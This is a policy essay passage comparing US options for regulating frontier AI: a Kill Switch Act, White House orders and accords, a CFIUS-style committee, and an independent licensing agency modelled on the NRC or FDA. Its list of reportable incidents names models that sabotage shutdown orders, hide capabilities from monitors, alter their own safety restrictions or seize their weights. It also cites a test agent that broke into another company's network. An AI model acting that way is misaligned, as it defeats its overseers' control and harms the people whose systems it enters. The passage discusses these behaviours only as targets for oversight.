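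Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. The department would also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or utility that depends on the model. Oddly, the binding rule is due in 90 days, while CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down.

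A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", far longer than FRONTIER's 72 hours. The bill lists four kinds:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
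- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security can determine that an incident has occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the department must check that the company has obeyed. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

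Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million, twice FRONTIER's maximum. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so the company would have to persuade the secretary or a court to end the shutdown. FRONTIER would instead require the government to renew its case every 90 days.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that breach began in a test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. A court might hold that an agent breaking into another company's network has left the test, whatever its developer intended. Congress would do better to write that into the bill.

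### From an off switch to a licence

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must find that an incident has already occurred. Some of the listed incidents do no damage, so the department could act early against a model that hides its abilities from its monitors, but not against one that follows instructions and has a dangerous skill. Most of the risks in the senators' 2024 framework, such as help with a biological weapon, involve a model that does what its user asks.

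To turn the bill into a licensing law, Congress would have to require developers to get approval before releasing a model, regardless of how much the model earned in the previous year. It would also need to specify what a developer must prove, give the department access to the model and its test results, and set a deadline for the decision. The secretary would need the power to refuse or withdraw approval because of a risk, without waiting for an incident.

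Some of the bill would still be useful. The gentler measures would make good licence conditions, since a regulator could approve a model on the understanding that one of its capabilities might later be disabled. CISA would also have the power to issue subpoenas and carry out on-site inspections, which Commerce's testing body lacks.

### CISA's capacity

CISA is larger than either of the Commerce Department's candidates, with a budget of nearly $3 billion a year. But its staff fell from about 3,400 in January 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year, after cuts and departures under the Trump administration. It also had no Senate-confirmed director for almost all of 2025. The Kill Switch Act gives every important task to the Secretary of Homeland Security, "acting through the Director", and authorizes no extra staff or money.

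The agency has struggled with a similar job. In 2022 Congress told it to require companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents. It had more than three years to write the final rules and missed the October 2025 deadline, whereas the Kill Switch Act would give it 90 days.

CISA's staff understand how intruders get into networks and which failures would hurt the public most. This knowledge would help with the cyber part of a licence, but the agency has much less to offer on biological weapons or on models that deceive their operators. For most of the work, it would have to borrow testers from CAISI or Energy's laboratories. CISA would also face the same candour problem as a CAISI with licensing powers, since its usual work depends on companies volunteering information about their weaknesses.

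### The chemical-plant precedent

Homeland Security has run something close to a licensing system. In 2006, Congress gave it power to regulate high-risk chemical sites because it feared that terrorists might attack a plant or steal its materials. The programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007 and later became CISA's responsibility.

A company had to complete an online survey if it held more than a set amount of any one of about 300 chemicals. The department used the answers to sort sites into risk tiers. High-risk sites, about 3,200 by 2023, had to write a security plan, which the department reviewed and then enforced through inspections. It could fine a site and eventually order it to stop operating. The main difference from a licence was that a site could keep running while the department reviewed its plan.

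Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan because it lacked a particular security measure. Companies could therefore choose between a higher fence and more guards, for example, as long as the result was secure enough. An AI law that required "sufficient" safeguards would work in much the same way. This approach is sensible when sites differ, but it makes each review slow because officials have to judge a whole plan rather than check items off a list.

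By late 2011, more than four years after the rules appeared, the department had received thousands of plans but approved none. In 2013 Congress's audit office estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years. Congress rewrote the programme in 2014, the department simplified its reviews, and by 2018 it had largely cleared the backlog.

The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate. CISA could no longer require inspections or make companies check their workers against the terrorist watchlist. In January 2024 an intruder got into the online system that held the sites' surveys and security plans, though CISA said it found no evidence of stolen data. An AI licensing office would be an even more attractive target for hackers, because it would hold records of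 how to attack networks.

A frontier licensing office would have about five main applicants instead of thousands, so it would be less likely to build up such a queue. But each application would be much harder to judge, and a developer can't sell a new model while waiting for a licence. The chemical programme shows that Homeland Security can learn to regulate private companies, though it took about a decade. A licensing law with an expiry date could also lapse, as the chemical programme's did.

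### What the White House has built

The White House can move faster because it does not need to wait for Congress or create an agency. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. After objections from industry and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, the signed order allowed up to 30 days.

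*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to design a voluntary review within 60 days, in consultation with White House offices and NIST. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director would decide using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access before any outside partner and work with officials to choose which partners got access next. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help people make bioweapons but posed no threat to networks would not qualify.

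The order includes a disclaimer that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance, but this does not stop an agency from using powers it already has under other laws. When Commerce used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, it may have gone against the spirit of the order, but it did not break the order's terms.

Officials then negotiated the review standards with the developers. The Financial Times reported "advanced talks" on 1 July, and by 27 July the companies were commenting on a draft, according to Lau and colleagues. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

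The next step was the accord of 29 September, a one-page promise by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". The accord includes no government auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign.

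On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces in full. The Force's task is to "coordinate" federal work on AI, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump named four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief. He cited no statute or executive order and mentioned no staff or budget.

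None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton has no background in technology, but he has experience with enforcement. The SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he chaired it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He cannot bring enforcement actions as head of the Force, and his intelligence post gives him no power to license or fine an American company.

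The Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be. If the count began with the announcement, the deadline would fall at the start of February. The Force will also examine how agencies could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting.

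On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and set some dates. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. The statement, as reported, gives no penalty for missing a date.

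The FTC might supply one. It can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and never hired an auditor. But the suit would punish the company for the broken promise rather than for the dangerous model, and a company could protect itself by promising less.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What it can require of a developer | Who can end it |
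|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Executive order | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | Any president, with another order |
| September accord | A signed promise | Nothing a court would enforce | Any company, by withdrawing |
| Super Intelligence Force | A presidential announcement | Nothing | The president, at any time |
| Committee modelled on CFIUS | Would need a statute | Whatever conditions the statute allows | Congress |

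### Is this already licensing?

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did. Officials set the standard a model has to meet, influence who gets it first, and have asked a company to delay its general release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, also calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, citing the restrictions on Anthropic and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The law firm Ropes & Gray came close to the same view in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which describes the June order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

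Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, Fortune (2026) reported. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that month "bad news".

The label may not fit. No law required OpenAI to wait, and a company might agree to a delay because it shares the government's concern or wants a good relationship with a large customer. Both main examples also date from June, before the review framework existed. If a court ruled that serving a model over the internet isn't an export, much of the threat behind the requests would disappear.

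Still, the administration itself says the export order came after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. That supports the critics, and "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of the summer of 2026. Whether it still applies depends on what officials would do if a company refused now, which outsiders can't tell because the framework is unpublished.

For a developer, this arrangement can be worse than a real licence. A company that is refused a licence normally gets a written decision it can challenge, but one that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal, and the June order states that it creates no enforceable rights. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a rival in which his family had invested. Both groups want to keep the power to restrict models but have Congress set it out in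 law, with published standards and a fair procedure.

### Speed, intelligence and permanence

The White House has moved quickly. It had a review framework about two months after the June order. On 14 July, less than two weeks after the order's deadline, it announced Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for fixing software flaws that AI models discover. None of the licensing bills would produce a working regulator that quickly.

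The other real advantage is access to intelligence. Suppose a test shows that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software. The NSA may know that a hostile government already has a tool that does this, so releasing the model would change little, or it may know that nobody has one yet. A commission outside the security agencies might never find out. But any licensing body could get such advice from the NSA, as the Kill Switch Act's consultation rule suggests, so this is a stronger reason to consult the intelligence agencies than to put one of their leaders in charge.

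Responsibility is already unclear, and a developer that wants a firm answer before a launch might not know whom to ask. The NSA decides which models count, Commerce tests them and can send export letters, Treasury runs Gold Eagle, and Clayton coordinates. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that in November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters.

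Courts and the public also have less oversight of the White House than of an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot use that law to challenge his decisions as arbitrary. In 1993 a federal appeals court decided that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to President Reagan's task force on deregulation, which consisted of the vice president and senior officials. The Super Intelligence Force looks similar, and if it only advises and coordinates, it may be able to keep its records secret for years.

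Finally, the next president can undo all of this in a day. Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and 17 months later signed an order with its own review of new models. Developers spend years planning data centres and training runs, and a rule that the next president may revoke gives them little reason to build expensive safeguards around it.

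### A committee like CFIUS

An interagency committee set up by statute would keep some of these advantages and last longer. The four senators suggested the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) as the model.

The nine voting members of CFIUS are the heads of the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, the US trade representative, and the head of the White House science office. The director of national intelligence and the labor secretary are nonvoting members. Treasury chairs the committee and chooses one or more agencies to lead the work on each case, depending on the subject.

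The intelligence director assesses the threat the foreign buyer poses. The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 if it opens an investigation. It can approve a deal on the condition that sensitive data stays in the United States. When agencies disagree, the dispute moves from staff to more senior officials and then to department heads. If they still cannot agree, they send the case to the president with their differing views, and he has 15 days to decide.

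Many companies file with CFIUS even when they don't have to, because the president can break up a risky deal years after it closes, while a cleared deal is normally safe. AI developers now face a similar review, which they can skip only at some risk. Unlike the AI review, CFIUS has deadlines, limits on what it can consider, and reporting requirements, all set by Congress.

For AI, CAISI and the national laboratories could do the testing, Homeland Security could represent infrastructure companies, and Energy could judge nuclear risks. Choosing a chair would be harder, because no department has quite the same position on AI that Treasury has on foreign investment. Treasury suits the present committee on foreign investment because it generally wants that investment to continue and so balances the security agencies.

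The model's main weakness is that only the president can block a deal. Courts cannot review the president's decision itself, although a federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls* (2014) that a company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. In December 2024, for example, the committee could not agree on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, and Biden blocked the deal the next month. Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and approved the purchase in June, with conditions. The companies had offered more by then, but it is hard to believe that the security risk had changed enough to explain the reversal.

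A committee therefore deals well with scattered expertise and unclear responsibility but badly with political control. Congress could let it refuse licences by majority vote, subject to appeal in court, but most voting members would still be department heads whom the president can dismiss.

### The network-breaking model in both homes

The Kill Switch Act would not require the developer whose model can break into well-defended networks to tell Homeland Security about that ability. The break-ins happened during tests, and the Act does not count a dangerous ability alone as an incident. The developer could release the model to everyone and keep using it internally, as long as it could switch the model off.

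Suppose three months later, criminals get around the model's refusals and use it to break into a hospital chain. If the attack causes $40 million in damage and no deaths, it is probably not a covered incident, because the model did what its users asked and the damage is below the threshold. If the damage is $150 million, the secretary could probably act, though the company might argue that the criminals were the model's "operators" and intended the result. The secretary could then order the company to suspend the attackers' accounts and disable the model's hacking ability. Meanwhile, the competitor a few months behind could release its own model.

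If CISA were given licensing power, it could draw up a sensible list of first customers, because it knows which utilities and hospitals have the weakest networks and which have staff who could use the model to repair them. It would still need CAISI or a national laboratory to test whether the public version's safeguards worked.

Under White House coordination, the developer would probably ask the NSA whether its model was covered, and the NSA would confirm that it was. The government would get access to the model for up to 30 days and would help choose the trusted partners. Officials might then ask the developer to delay a general release, and the developer would probably agree, with the Anthropic case in mind. Defenders would get the model first, within weeks, which is about as good a result as any of the other options could offer.

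But the developer would not know what it had to do to end the delay, because the standard is secret. Its competitor might get easier terms, and nobody outside could compare them. The developer could keep using the model internally during the delay. The accord covers models in training, so an outside auditor might look at that internal use, but the auditor would report to the developer's own board.

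Under a CFIUS-style committee, the same developer would submit a filing, and a lead agency would handle the case within a 90-day limit. The developer would probably agree in writing that, until the safeguards passed another test, it would sell only to companies that maintain widely used software. If Commerce wanted a general release and Homeland Security did not, the case would go to the president, and the developer's chief executive would probably call him before the file arrived.

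## A new independent agency

Under a committee like CFIUS, a developer that disliked a licensing decision could appeal to the president. Supporters of a new independent agency hope to prevent that by giving the decision to experts who aren't controlled by a cabinet secretary or the president. A new agency could keep licensing away from the secretaries, but because of a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, it almost certainly could not protect its leaders from the president.

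One argument for a new agency is that it could focus on AI. AI is a small part of the work of every department that might license it, and a secretary dealing with a hurricane or a trade war may leave an application waiting. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) argues that a standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place, and that the task would be less likely to be neglected in favor of a department's older duties.

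A new agency would also have no exports to promote and no research programme that depends on the companies it licenses. Its leaders could be specialists with fixed terms of perhaps five years, long enough to learn from their early decisions.

Supporters also want rules written for AI, unlike export law, which doesn't cover sales to American customers. But Congress could write the same rules and have the Commerce Department administer them, so this is an argument for a new statute, not a new agency.

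### Who has asked for one

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of advanced AI. Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and Hawley was its senior Republican. OpenAI and Microsoft made the same request to the Commerce Department that summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. Google disagreed and wanted a body like NIST to advise existing regulators.

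That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, which proposed an "independent oversight body" to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models and audit applicants.

All three men have since moved away from the idea. Altman told another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would let CAISI test models but not veto their release. Blumenthal and Hawley turned to the Energy Department in 2025, though their bill would have the department consider whether a new agency should eventually take over.

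The most detailed current plan is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. After moving the testing institute out of Commerce, Congress would put a commission in charge, with neither party holding more than a bare majority of the seats. The commission would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the senators' 2024 framework.
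- A compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Their owners would have to track their hardware and vet their customers.
- An application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and sector, and a product very similar to one already licensed would get automatic approval.

The compute threshold looks much too low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, a data centre would need a little over three years to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations that require a training licence. The regulator would have to license many small data centres that could not realistically train a covered model alone. The application licence would also require it to license thousands of ordinary software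 companies.

ControlAI also proposes an expert board with the power to shut down dangerous models, but does not explain how the board would relate to the commissioners. Under *Arthrex*, the commissioners would have to be able to overrule the board's members unless the president appointed them with Senate confirmation. ControlAI is open to Congress leaving the institute in Commerce, moving it to Energy or Homeland Security, or creating a committee like CFIUS. It advises against putting the institute in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with AI companies.

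An earlier campaign group, the Center for AI Policy, published a model bill in 2024 to create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The bill would have sorted models into four levels of concern, with a fast exemption for products such as fraud detectors. More recently, campaigners have put less weight on which agency should be in charge. In a letter of 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but named no agency to run them.

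Two 2026 bills would create a department rather than an independent commission. One reached the House in June and has no listed co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The other is from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a "cabinet-level" agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. After an initial pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

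That pause would last until the new agency was running and had set its rules. A slow start would stop advanced development, rather than leave models unregulated as it does under most designs. The companies would therefore have a strong interest in helping the agency open, and opponents of AI would have a reason to delay it.

Two other proposals have less detail. According to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wants an agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposes a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) but leaves open whether it should grant licences.

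Some lawmakers would rather build on existing institutions. An opinion piece from Rep. Liccardo's office argues that AI needs a referee more than a regulator. CAISI would identify the industry's best practices, and companies that met them would be protected from liability under state law for the type of risk those practices address. CAISI could raise its standards as practices improved, without writing a new regulation each time. This would not be a licence, because a company could ignore the standards if it was willing to risk a lawsuit.

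### Ninety years of independence, and the end of it

Independent commissions got their legal protection from a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, one of its commissioners, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the reasons the law allowed. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners in this way, because the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Congress gave many later commissions similar protection.

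In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court narrowed the rule by holding that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) at will. It formally left the rule in place for commissions, so for the next few years a commission was the safest design for an independent regulator.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review. It also let the White House budget office adjust their spending plans, and bound their staff to the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. It exempted the Federal Reserve's work on interest rates. The order would require a new AI commission to submit its rule on "sufficient" safeguards for review, but probably not each licence decision.

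In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it for him. The decision overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

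The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Court treated the FTC as an executive agency because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues on the government's behalf. A licensing agency would need at least the first two powers and would normally have the third. Roberts also wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and refusing OpenAI a licence would fit that description. Sunstein thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could still create an independent AI commission, and even that may be slightly optimistic for a commission that grants licences.

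The Court left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, from removal. It also set the Federal Reserve apart because of its roots in the early national banks. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against the president's attempt to dismiss a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection, whereas *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Neither reading would help an AI commission, because it would lack the Fed's historical roots.

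The majority also argues that independence makes an agency less accountable to voters. If a commission wrongly approves a model that helps someone attack a power grid, voters cannot remove the commissioners, but they can remove a president. The majority adds that an agency insulated from the president often becomes more obedient to Congress, which controls its funding and its statute. Supporters of independence can answer that elections come too rarely to correct a particular licensing decision, and that a president could favour one company long before voters found out.

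### What Congress can still protect

Congress could write removal protection into an AI law anyway. If a court struck it down, the rest of the law would probably survive, since the Supreme Court has usually cut out such clauses and left the agency running. But Congress would then have created a powerful licensing agency under the president's control, which it might never have agreed to do. The Congressional Research Service reports Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning that taking the power back would probably require enough votes to override a veto. Writing the licensing powers on the assumption that the president will control the agency would be safer.

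A commission still has some legal advantages over a single head. When an administrator leaves, the law on vacancies generally lets the president name an acting replacement without waiting for the Senate, but it does not apply to members of an independent commission. Congress can also require a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before the commission acts. The Congressional Research Service lists both as options after *Slaughter*.

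Suppose an AI commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and granting a licence takes four votes. The president's party would need at least one vote from a member outside the party. If the president dismissed the two members from outside the party, the remaining three could not grant any licences. Developers would lose sales every week and would press the president to nominate replacements, whom the Senate would have to confirm.

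A party limit is much weaker without the four-vote rule. The FTC could keep operating with only Republicans after Trump dismissed its two Democrats, because the law caps the number of seats one party can hold but does not require the president to fill the others.

Applying the four-vote rule to emergency orders would be harmful, because a commission without enough members could not stop a dangerous model already in use. A president could disable the commission by dismissing a few members. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and unions, lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members. Congress should therefore require broad agreement to license a model, but let the chair act alone to suspend one for a short time. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the chair similarly takes over the commission's emergency powers during an accident.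 The four-vote rule would also let two stubborn commissioners block every application.

Procedural rules offer another protection against presidential pressure. A president can dismiss a commissioner who refused a licence, but the remaining members would still have to vote again to grant it and give reasons that fit the evidence. A court could reject those reasons. Congress could also require formal hearings, in which outsiders may not lobby the decision-makers privately. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that this ban covers the president and his staff. A developer's chief executive could still call the White House, but officials there could not lawfully pass the message on in private. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply to agencies generally, though the administration might use *Slaughter* to challenge this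 ban.

Congress may find it easier to protect the independence of the people who test models than of those who decide on licenses. In *Slaughter* the Court distinguished executive power from work of "an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress do its own job. Congress could try putting the testers in an office that, like the Government Accountability Office, reports to Congress and publishes its findings. The office would have a fairly good legal case if developers took part voluntarily, but a weaker one if it could force them to hand over their models, because it would then be acting against private parties.

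Other protections are less certain. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling raises doubts even about limits on dismissing lower-ranking officials and civil servants. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss AI commissioners only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would embarrass the president. The surest protection is still the life tenure of the federal judges who hear appeals.

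More lawsuits would probably follow. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that companies will use Gorsuch's separate opinion, which urges courts to limit vague grants of power and protect the right to a jury. A licensing law should therefore define "sufficient" safeguards and let the agency seek large fines in court rather than impose them itself.

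### Money, staff and CAISI

The Special Competitive Studies Project expects a standalone agency to cost the most to set up of any option, because it would start without lawyers, computer systems or a personnel office. Small federal agencies often buy payroll and similar services from larger ones, which would reduce the cost. Secure computers and skilled testers would cost much more, but the agency could get many of them by taking over CAISI.

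Transferring CAISI to the new agency would give it people who already know the companies' models. It would also take the testers away from BIS, which relied on them in June 2026. Congress could let both agencies use the same staff, but it would have to specify in the statute whose work came first. FedScoop reported in June that the draft Great American AI Act would have written CAISI into law as part of Commerce. A later Congress would have had to undo that before moving CAISI.

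ControlAI wants the companies to fund the regulator through fees. If the agency cost $100 million a year, the amount in that draft, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. That is about 0.6% of what a developer at the threshold of the July FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI in an average year, so the companies could easily afford it. The Special Competitive Studies Project notes the risk that an agency funded by fees may start trying to please the companies that pay them.

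Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fee in the statute and charging it regardless of what the agency decides. It should not rely on the agency's head to request the money. The CFPB can draw its funds from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024, but in February 2025 Trump's acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter.

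How much a new agency would duplicate other regulators' work depends on how much it covers. In 2023 critics objected that a hospital's AI and a transport company's AI need different rules, and that specialist regulators already understand those industries. A licence for a few frontier models, based on catastrophic risks, would overlap little with those regulators' work. ControlAI's application licence would overlap more, because a medical product would need approval from both the AI agency and the Food and Drug Administration. Dropping that licence would remove most of the duplication and paperwork.

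### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the example supporters mention most often. A company usually talks to NRC staff for months or years before applying for a reactor license. The staff first check that the application is complete, then examine the reactor's design and how it would behave in an accident. They send the company written questions, and weak answers can add months to the review. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also gives public advice. People who live nearby can challenge the plan before administrative judges, and the commissioners hold their own hearing before voting.

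The process is thorough and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design application. NRC staff took about three and a half years to review it. The NRC charges companies a little over $300 an hour for its time and recovers nearly all of its budget through fees.

The commissioners sometimes disagree in public. In February 2012, almost four years after the application, they voted four to one to approve two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because he wanted binding promises about safety changes after the Fukushima disaster. A single administrator with his views could have refused the licence or made those promises a condition of it.

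The Vogtle reactors were the first that the NRC had cleared for construction since 1978, and critics of licensing often cite that gap as a warning. The gap is limited evidence against licensing, because hardly anyone applied for much of that time, and high construction costs, slow growth in demand and cheap gas also deterred companies. But NuScale's experience shows that the review itself can be slow. An official will answer to Congress for approving a reactor that melts down, but not because a safe reactor was never built. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

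The White House has also pushed for speed. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in December 2025, after about 18 months and well ahead of the original schedule. The faster review might reflect better management, political pressure or both. Hanson's dismissal shows that the NRC, the standard example of an independent licensor, had lost much of its independence a year before *Slaughter*.

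### How the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the better model for frontier AI, although it isn't an independent agency. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and its commissioner reports to the secretary.

A drug company needs two kinds of permission. Before testing a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its laboratory results and trial plan. It can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands. To sell the drug, the company then needs the agency's explicit approval.

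In fiscal 2026 the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million, which is small compared with the cost of the trials. The FDA aims to decide within about 12 months of receiving an application for a new type of drug, or eight months for a priority drug. Before Congress introduced these fees in 1992, reviews often took more than two years. The companies agreed to pay in return for deadlines, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. The faster reviews are the best evidence that a single-mission safety agency need not keep getting slower. Some critics now think the FDA has become too eager to approve drugs, partly because fees provide nearly half its budget.

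The FDA can approve a drug with conditions, such as limiting it to specially trained doctors or requiring another study. Withdrawing approval is slower. FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a large trial found no benefit, but it stayed on the market until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard, as the secretary did in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin.

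The FDA has already had to adapt to software. Since 2022, the law has let makers of medical devices, including AI diagnostic tools, submit a plan for future changes with their original application. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. A similar NRC rule lets nuclear plant operators make changes without permission if they add no more than minimal risk.

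| Feature | Would it suit frontier models? |
|---|---|
| Small trials before general sale (FDA) | Yes. A developer could start with a few vetted customers |
| Changes within agreed limits (both) | Yes for better filters and minor updates, but not for training that adds dangerous skills |
| Inspectors who work at the site (NRC) | Yes. They could also watch how a company uses a model internally |
| A target for accident risk, such as one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation (NRC) | Not yet. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model |
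| Trials that measure a typical patient's response (FDA) | Only partly. Attackers search for the cases that a test missed |
| A full hearing before withdrawal (FDA) | Only alongside a quick power to suspend |

Even an eight-month review would take up a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. An AI agency would need to finish ordinary reviews in weeks or a few months, which would be possible only if testing began before the developer applied. The agency would have about five main applicants, so its staff could follow each model from the start of training.

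The FDA's position inside a department has mattered at least once. In December 2011 its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to let girls of any age buy the Plan B morning-after pill without a prescription, but Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled her. An agency outside the department would not have had a secretary to overrule it. But President Obama publicly supported Sebelius, and today a president could dismiss the head of either kind of agency. The protection that worked came from a court, which could compare the decision with the evidence. In 2013 a federal judge found that the decision was politically motivated and ordered the government to lift the restriction.

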